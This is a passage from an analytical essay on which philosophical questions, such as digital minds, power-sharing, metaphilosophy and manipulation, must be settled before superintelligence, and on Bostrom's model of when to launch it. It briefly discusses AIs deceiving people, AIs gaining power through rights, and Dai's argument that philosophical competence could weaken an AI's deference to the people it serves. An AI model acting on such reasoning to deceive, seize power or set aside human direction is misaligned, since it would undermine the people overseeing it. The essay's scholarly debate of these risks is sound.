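In the 2025 paper, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against the view that everything depends on AI alignment, which they attribute to Yudkowsky among others. On that view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take over regardless of any other preparation, and one with the right goals could solve people's remaining problems for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. Searching for drugs by hand has limited benefit if AI will soon do it much faster, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for AI to help govern it. But they expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions go on making decisions at roughly their present speed, as if the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster and lasted only 31 hours.

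Some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help. The leaders of a country or an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to seize power. If they succeeded, they would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI might also damage public debate before anyone has an AI that can repair it.

Other problems arise later but need an early start. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so those in power during an intelligence explosion may be chosen well before it. Early rules can also last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has been effectively unchanged for almost 60 years, and governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons.

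The third part of the argument is that people will make some agreements only while they don't know who will win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have equal chances of reaching superintelligence first, and that each values its share of the world's resources at the square root of that share. If the winner takes everything, each country can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If they agree that the loser will get 20%, each can expect 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67, so both should sign before either wins. But once a country has won, it would be tempted to break the agreement, because keeping everything is worth 1 to it and honouring the deal only 0.89. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the agreement is binding, but it's far from clear how anyone could enforce it against a country with a superintelligence.

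Even people who plan to rely on superintelligence need to prepare for it. Collecting data and defining problems well could make AI useful for a given task months sooner. Procurement rules could prevent officials from using it at a critical moment. Developers will also influence whether an AI adviser flatters or challenges politicians, and whether only a few people have access to it.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since he never proposed leaving politics to our successors. Most of the examples concern institutions and treaties, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect an intelligence explosion to bring conceptual breakthroughs on subjects such as consciousness and infinite ethics. Their argument sets a deadline for workable answers to some philosophical questions, but it isn't a case against deferring traditional philosophy in general.

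### Digital minds

The clearest example is the moral status of digital minds, meaning computer systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. Bostrom recognised its practical importance in 1997, but the contents page of the Global Priorities Institute's 2020 agenda has no heading for it. By the time the institute closed, it listed nine philosophy publications under "Digital Minds", nearly all from 2024 or later. They include *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and colleagues, and *Against Willing AI Servitude* (2025), by Bales. The institute's psychologists also surveyed experts in 2025 about when digital minds might appear.

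MacAskill and Moorhouse include digital minds among the problems for which some opportunities will close early. Chicken farming suggests why, because an industry of that size is very hard to reform once it exists. They note that people slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, and that modern broilers grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s. Companies could copy a digital mind far more quickly than farmers can breed a chicken. Protecting digital minds too much could also be dangerous, since concern for AI welfare might rule out some methods of controlling AI, and rights could leave AI systems better placed to take power. But AIs with some freedom to pursue their own goals might have less reason to deceive people.

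Philosophers could leave a complete theory of consciousness to their successors, but lawmakers and companies will have to decide how to treat systems that might be conscious, because doing nothing is also a decision. The urgent task is to find rules that would be tolerable whichever theory turned out to be true. MacAskill and Moorhouse made preparing for digital minds one of their recommendations in 2025. According to MacAskill's page on the website of Forethought, the research group he has since joined, the two published a further essay, "Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness", in March 2026.

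| Question | Who treats it as urgent | Who would mostly defer it | What the disagreement turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is ultimately valuable? | Gloor, where it bears on preventing suffering | Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill | Whether the worst losses come before the reflection |
| How can people make a particular kind of AI safe? | Bostrom, after analysis and capacity-building | Ord in 2014 | How much time is left |
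| How should people treat digital minds? | MacAskill and Moorhouse | People who think alignment decides everything | Whether early rules will last |
| How should rival countries share power? | MacAskill and Moorhouse | People who think alignment decides everything | Whether a winner would still agree to share |

### How far the influence goes

Only some of this work clearly derives from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Grace discussed Bostrom's chapter directly, using a reading guide from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Ord's essay mentions neither man, but Ough describes Ord as one of Bostrom's first recruits. The essay is dated July 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out, so the influence could have run either way. In the interviews MichaelA collected, MacAskill does not credit Bostrom with the long reflection.

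Greaves and colleagues often cite Bostrom's work, including *Superintelligence*, and cite Ord's essay in several sections. They also cite a Yudkowsky post on whether slower economic growth would improve the chances of safe AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse refer to Bostrom on crucial considerations and Yudkowsky for a view they reject.

The influence of Bostrom's broader ideas is therefore well documented. Crary (2023), a critic of longtermism, also traces the term "existential risk" to him. There is much less evidence that his short argument about philosophy shaped what came later, and Yudkowsky's rules for doing philosophy seem not to have influenced these documents.

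### Funders, critics and two closures

These people worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. They also depended on some of the same donors. According to Ough, the biggest donor to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was Open Philanthropy, the fund of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the summer of 2022, staff from the institute and its neighbours travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts to longtermist causes. His business collapsed that autumn, and it emerged that he had swindled millions of people.

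Critics say people should judge a movement partly by whom it empowers. Adams, Crary and Gruen argue that effective altruists' ways of measuring good cannot capture long-standing structural injustice, which would distort their sense of what is urgent. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, replies that effective altruists already make rough estimates of the value of humanity's entire future, so critics need to explain why injustice is harder to estimate. Chappell adds that effective altruists should support structural reform if the evidence favours it. This defends the principle well, but Chappell expressly sets aside whether reliance on a few billionaires distorts the movement's organisations.

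Bostrom was writing about existential risks by 2001, several years before he had an institute or any large donors, so they can't have given him the idea. The Global Priorities Institute also published Thorstad's criticism of a central longtermist argument. But a few dissenting papers don't rule out donor influence, because donors can still affect which questions seem urgent by deciding which researchers to pay.

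The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's philosophy faculty, including a freeze on hiring and fundraising from 2020. The university said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research. Ough reports faults on both sides, including a former senior colleague's complaint that the institute had suffered heavily for being uncooperative. GPI also closed, at the end of July 2025, and gave no reason in its closing notice.

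Ord had argued in 2014 that reducing the risk of an organisation's collapse was a particularly important early investment. The dispute with Oxford also illustrates the time lags that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a successful forecasting project at the Future of Humanity Institute and wanted to extend it worldwide before a second wave. Philanthropists offered funding, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, and the expansion never happened.

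## Whether philosophy can be left to AI, and whether the deadline can be moved

Bostrom's advice to leave some eternal questions for later depends on someone being able to answer them later. It also treats the intelligence explosion as something to prepare for rather than postpone. By 2026, AI reasoned well enough to give some evidence on whether it could take over philosophy, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky held very different views on when anyone should build superintelligence.

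### The case for deferral

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog sets out the optimistic view in detail in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). He gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even AIs that fell short would probably get closer than humans do. Philosophers don't need laboratories or clinical trials, so a large population of capable AIs should make faster progress in philosophy than in medicine. He also argues that natural selection never favored solving philosophical puzzles, yet humans gained some philosophical ability as they became clever for other reasons. Engineers who aim at that ability directly should be able to do better.

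Philosophy is difficult to leave to AI because nobody can look up the answers. One proposal, the "escalating ladder", relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, until the AIs were somewhat better than the graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan of Carl Shulman's is arguably more promising. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would then put the philosophical questions to whichever one did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting.

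Either plan could fail. The ladder might produce an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian who reason equally well and never agree. Shulman's plan might pick an excellent physicist with the wrong moral intuitions, which success in physics would not correct. In a podcast from Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate their successors as well as the ladder requires. The speakers also considered the danger that people would reject moral conclusions that looked weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. That seems a real risk for any scheme with human graders on the bottom rung, because graders in 1700 would have found some moral views that people now take for granted absurd.

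### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, has argued for more than a decade that some of the hardest philosophy may have to come first. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Dai (2013) considers an AI that takes charge of the universe and tries to make the best use of it. To know which arrangements of matter are valuable, the AI needs moral philosophy, which depends on the philosophy of mind and metaphysics. It also needs sound theories of decision and knowledge, or it could keep making the same mistakes forever.

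An AI's builders could try to solve the philosophical problems themselves and code in the solutions, but they would have to anticipate every problem the AI might meet. They could instead have the AI consult simulated human philosophers, which wouldn't require anyone to understand what philosophers do. Such a system would be hard to test, and the AI might need superhuman power to run the simulations, which would make it powerful before it was wise. Their third option is to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm, which means solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

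The last option is close to applying Yudkowsky's executable philosophy to philosophy itself. Dai considered it perhaps the most promising, partly because so few people had tried it that nobody had shown it to be impossibly hard. According to Dai, Yudkowsky thought these problems weren't that hard relative to his own abilities. Dai thought they probably needed people much smarter than anyone now alive. He suggested enhancing human intelligence first and leaving the problems to those smarter people instead of to machines, since enhancement is ordinary science in which a first mistake need not be fatal.

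Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, added two routes that other people had proposed. One was the long reflection. The other was to build corrigible AIs, which accept correction and serve their users, and hope that enough users would care about philosophy to get the answers eventually. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most hopeful about corrigible AI. He argued in the comments that its overseers could work on metaphilosophy with its help, which should be easier than working on it now. He also suspected that AI might have more room to improve at philosophy than at technology, since humans are only just capable of philosophy.

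Dai replied that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem too. If humans have made little progress on it by the time they build human-level AI, the AI probably won't be much help either, and it will also be speeding up technological development. Companies will spend more on technical skill than on philosophical skill if that is what customers pay for. An AI's repeated questions about what its users want may also change their values.

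Shah's best point is that people already face most of these dangers without AI, so the dangers don't show that metaphilosophy must come before AI. Dai answers that if AI speeds up engineering much more than philosophy, people will face unfamiliar moral choices faster than they can think them through, even if philosophers are also working faster than ever.

Another commenter pointed out that physicists made quantum electrodynamics their most precise theory while its mathematics remained inconsistent, and suggested that AI developers might likewise get by without settling the foundations. Dai saw a significant chance that a pretty good future doesn't require much philosophy, but didn't want to rely on it. The comparison also omits that physicists could trust an inconsistent theory because they could check its predictions by experiment. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes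 philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering.

One reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) agreed that the subject was important but called it less urgent than regulation and AI safety, without which everyone might soon be dead. This objection uses Bostrom's own test against Dai. Dai replied that death isn't the worst outcome, and was personally a bit more frightened of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that was "aligned" in some narrow technical sense.

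Dai has since become less hopeful that an AI can be both obedient and wise. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a competent thinker should be uncertain about what values are, because philosophers have not settled the question. An AI that took this uncertainty seriously could not be sure that following human wishes was right. If Dai is correct, making an AI a better philosopher could weaken its commitment to the people it serves. Dai called the idea recent and was unsure how much to conclude from it.

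### What an AI has to get right early

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who was writing in a personal capacity, takes a position between Dai's and Bostrom's. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) treats philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People know how to apply "honest" in everyday life, but an AI that knows far more than they do will face situations where ordinary usage doesn't clearly settle what counts as honest. Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way to extend a concept. Someone deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments might refine the same starting values in several directions, and people may care which direction an AI takes even if none is objectively right. So he wants AIs to reason in ways that humans would endorse on reflection.

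Bostrom would leave some philosophy to more competent successors, who would be better at finding truths. But if some answers depend on human habits of thought, a successor could be cleverer than any human and still give answers that no human would accept. Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to know how humans would reason, and worries more about whether it would be disposed to reason that way itself.

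But he thinks people only need to take the next few steps well, and don't have to solve consciousness, decision theory or metaethics now, or even settle on a procedure for solving them. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that killing everyone or lying about its motives is unacceptable, and most philosophical mistakes are not permanent. Developers could first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to work out how to make AIs better philosophers.

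Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. Emotional rhetoric can be fair or unfair, and philosophers have no good account of the difference. An AI that can predict how a listener will respond to every possible wording will constantly have to judge which wordings are fair. It often can't ask people, because the case may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. Asking can also be manipulative if the AI knows that one wording will get a yes and another a no. The problem comes up early, because people will be talking to such AIs while using them to solve the other problems. If Carlsmith is right, the theory of manipulation belongs among Bostrom's urgent questions, though it is less famous than the problems Bostrom would put off.

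Some people have tried to recruit others to this kind of work. Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), reasoned that people choose better with wise advice, and that advanced AI would create many new situations where they needed it. He offered $25,000 in prizes with the research group AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the competition drew 90 entries, only one of which was obviously written by a language model without human help. Rudolf Laine won the largest award, $7,000, for essays on wisdom and AI. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for arguing, in AI Impacts' (2024) summary, that philosophy and wisdom lack a proper operationalization, or a description exact enough to work with. Dai makes nearly the same complaint. Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for asking whether people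 should just be building more datasets. Carlsmith also wants developers to collect examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, preferably by people deciding real cases, since academic papers contain few of those.

### Proofs and judgments

Bostrom's expectation has come closest to being fulfilled in mathematics, by AIs well short of superintelligence. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* reports that in November an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, made with the help of the company's model Claude. A mathematician who took Bostrom's joke about the Fields Medal seriously in 2014 and left such problems alone would have waited only about twelve years.

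The evidence on judgment looks different. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test that November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

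One likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, testing every step against fixed rules. Developers can therefore train a model on correct proofs and discard the bad attempts. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on fewer than one in ten. The low rate hardly matters when people can tell which ones. If a model wrote 4,000 philosophical arguments and 372 were sound, philosophers would have years of reading and no agreed way to pick out the good ones. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, whereas philosophers have argued for centuries about whether, and where, some well-known arguments go wrong.

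Carlsmith expects philosophy to be harder to evaluate than even other work that lacks proofs. Someone training an AI to forecast the distant future can grade it on shorter-term forecasts, but no experiment can test an ethical theory. The TASTE results weigh most against the ladder, which needs AIs that judge arguments better than the people who trained them. They also cast some doubt on Shulman's plan, which assumes that whatever works on checkable questions will also work on the rest.

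Still, the study is a poor substitute for a test of philosophy. Judging a research proposal takes a sense of what will prove feasible and useful, which a good philosopher may lack. The experts' labels aren't known to be correct, and humans match them only about 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, someone flipping a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from luck, and the difference between "near chance" and somewhat below it means little. The models' shortfall from 77% is harder to attribute to chance.

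More direct evidence is scarce. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates, but this is one reader's impression. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel maintains that human experts think differently from language models, and better. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) thought both parts of this claim could be challenged. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley's *AI philosophy competition*, which may soon provide better evidence, offers $11,000 for essays, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers are judging the entries, which were due by 31 October 2026, and will announce the results at the end of January. The results can show whether AI now writes philosophy that experts admire, but Dai wants to know whether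 the experts admire the right things.

### Stopping the clock

If the hardest philosophy must come first and is going slowly, people could try to gain time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. They consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith disputes one of the book's central arguments. He argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter.

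The treaty they propose has no end date. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. If that reading is right, Yudkowsky is leaving the problem to enhanced humans, much as Dai suggested in 2013. A long ban would also weaken both men's earlier advice. Work on Bostrom's eternal questions loses most of its value only if a superintelligence will answer them soon, and Yudkowsky's demand for answers within decades makes less sense if people have a century.

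Bostrom's own paper points the other way. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once increases life expectancy when

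(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by 5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die in that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after 9.4 years, with the risk at about 19%, it no longer exceeds the loss. By then roughly a fifth of the people alive at the start have died.

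Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also make life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
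| Also give extra years diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but the last column shows how much this depends on safety research going well. When progress is slow, an ordinary change in the discount rate turns an immediate launch into a wait of 29 years. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. The basic model also gives long delays if one is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. With a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years, and with no safety progress it is best never to launch.

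In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the paper doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence), because they can study the system itself and use it as an assistant. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Developers should pause for 1.3 years once they have AGI, whether or not they can speed up its development. If they can, they should reach it immediately, which means launching 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

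This brings the deadline closer for anyone working on an urgent philosophical question. In 2014, Bostrom counted that as a possible harm of technical progress. Accepting an earlier deadline is worthwhile only if the gains extend to philosophy. Researchers with a finished system can run many more tests of whether it obeys, but if Dai is right, they will be no closer to knowing what it ought to do or when its persuasion becomes manipulation.

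Bostrom doesn't base a policy recommendation on the model. He lists ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could drive research into secret military programmes, let chips and algorithms improve until progress resumes with a dangerous leap, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, but any such lead is currently a few months at most.

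His main caveat is that the model counts only people who are alive now. He leaves future generations, which were central to his earlier writing on existential risk, for later work. Including them can reverse the answer. When the risk is 1% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is better under the model, because waiting a year would save 0.1% of people but lose about 2.5%. For someone who cares about the whole future, a year's delay loses about three of the 10 billion galaxies that people could reach, but it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth over three million times as much. Waiting is then better, unless other dangers pose more than about a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year.

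In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is closer than most people to the kind of death Bostrom wants to prevent, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. A critic on LessWrong added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but was working out its implications because it might deserve some weight in a moral parliament. Another commenter defended him, arguing that the way people save, vote and have children suggests that most care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

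Anyone deciding when to build a superintelligence has to assume, before it exists, some answer to the question of how much future people count. This is a question in population ethics that would otherwise be an obvious one to leave to the superintelligence.
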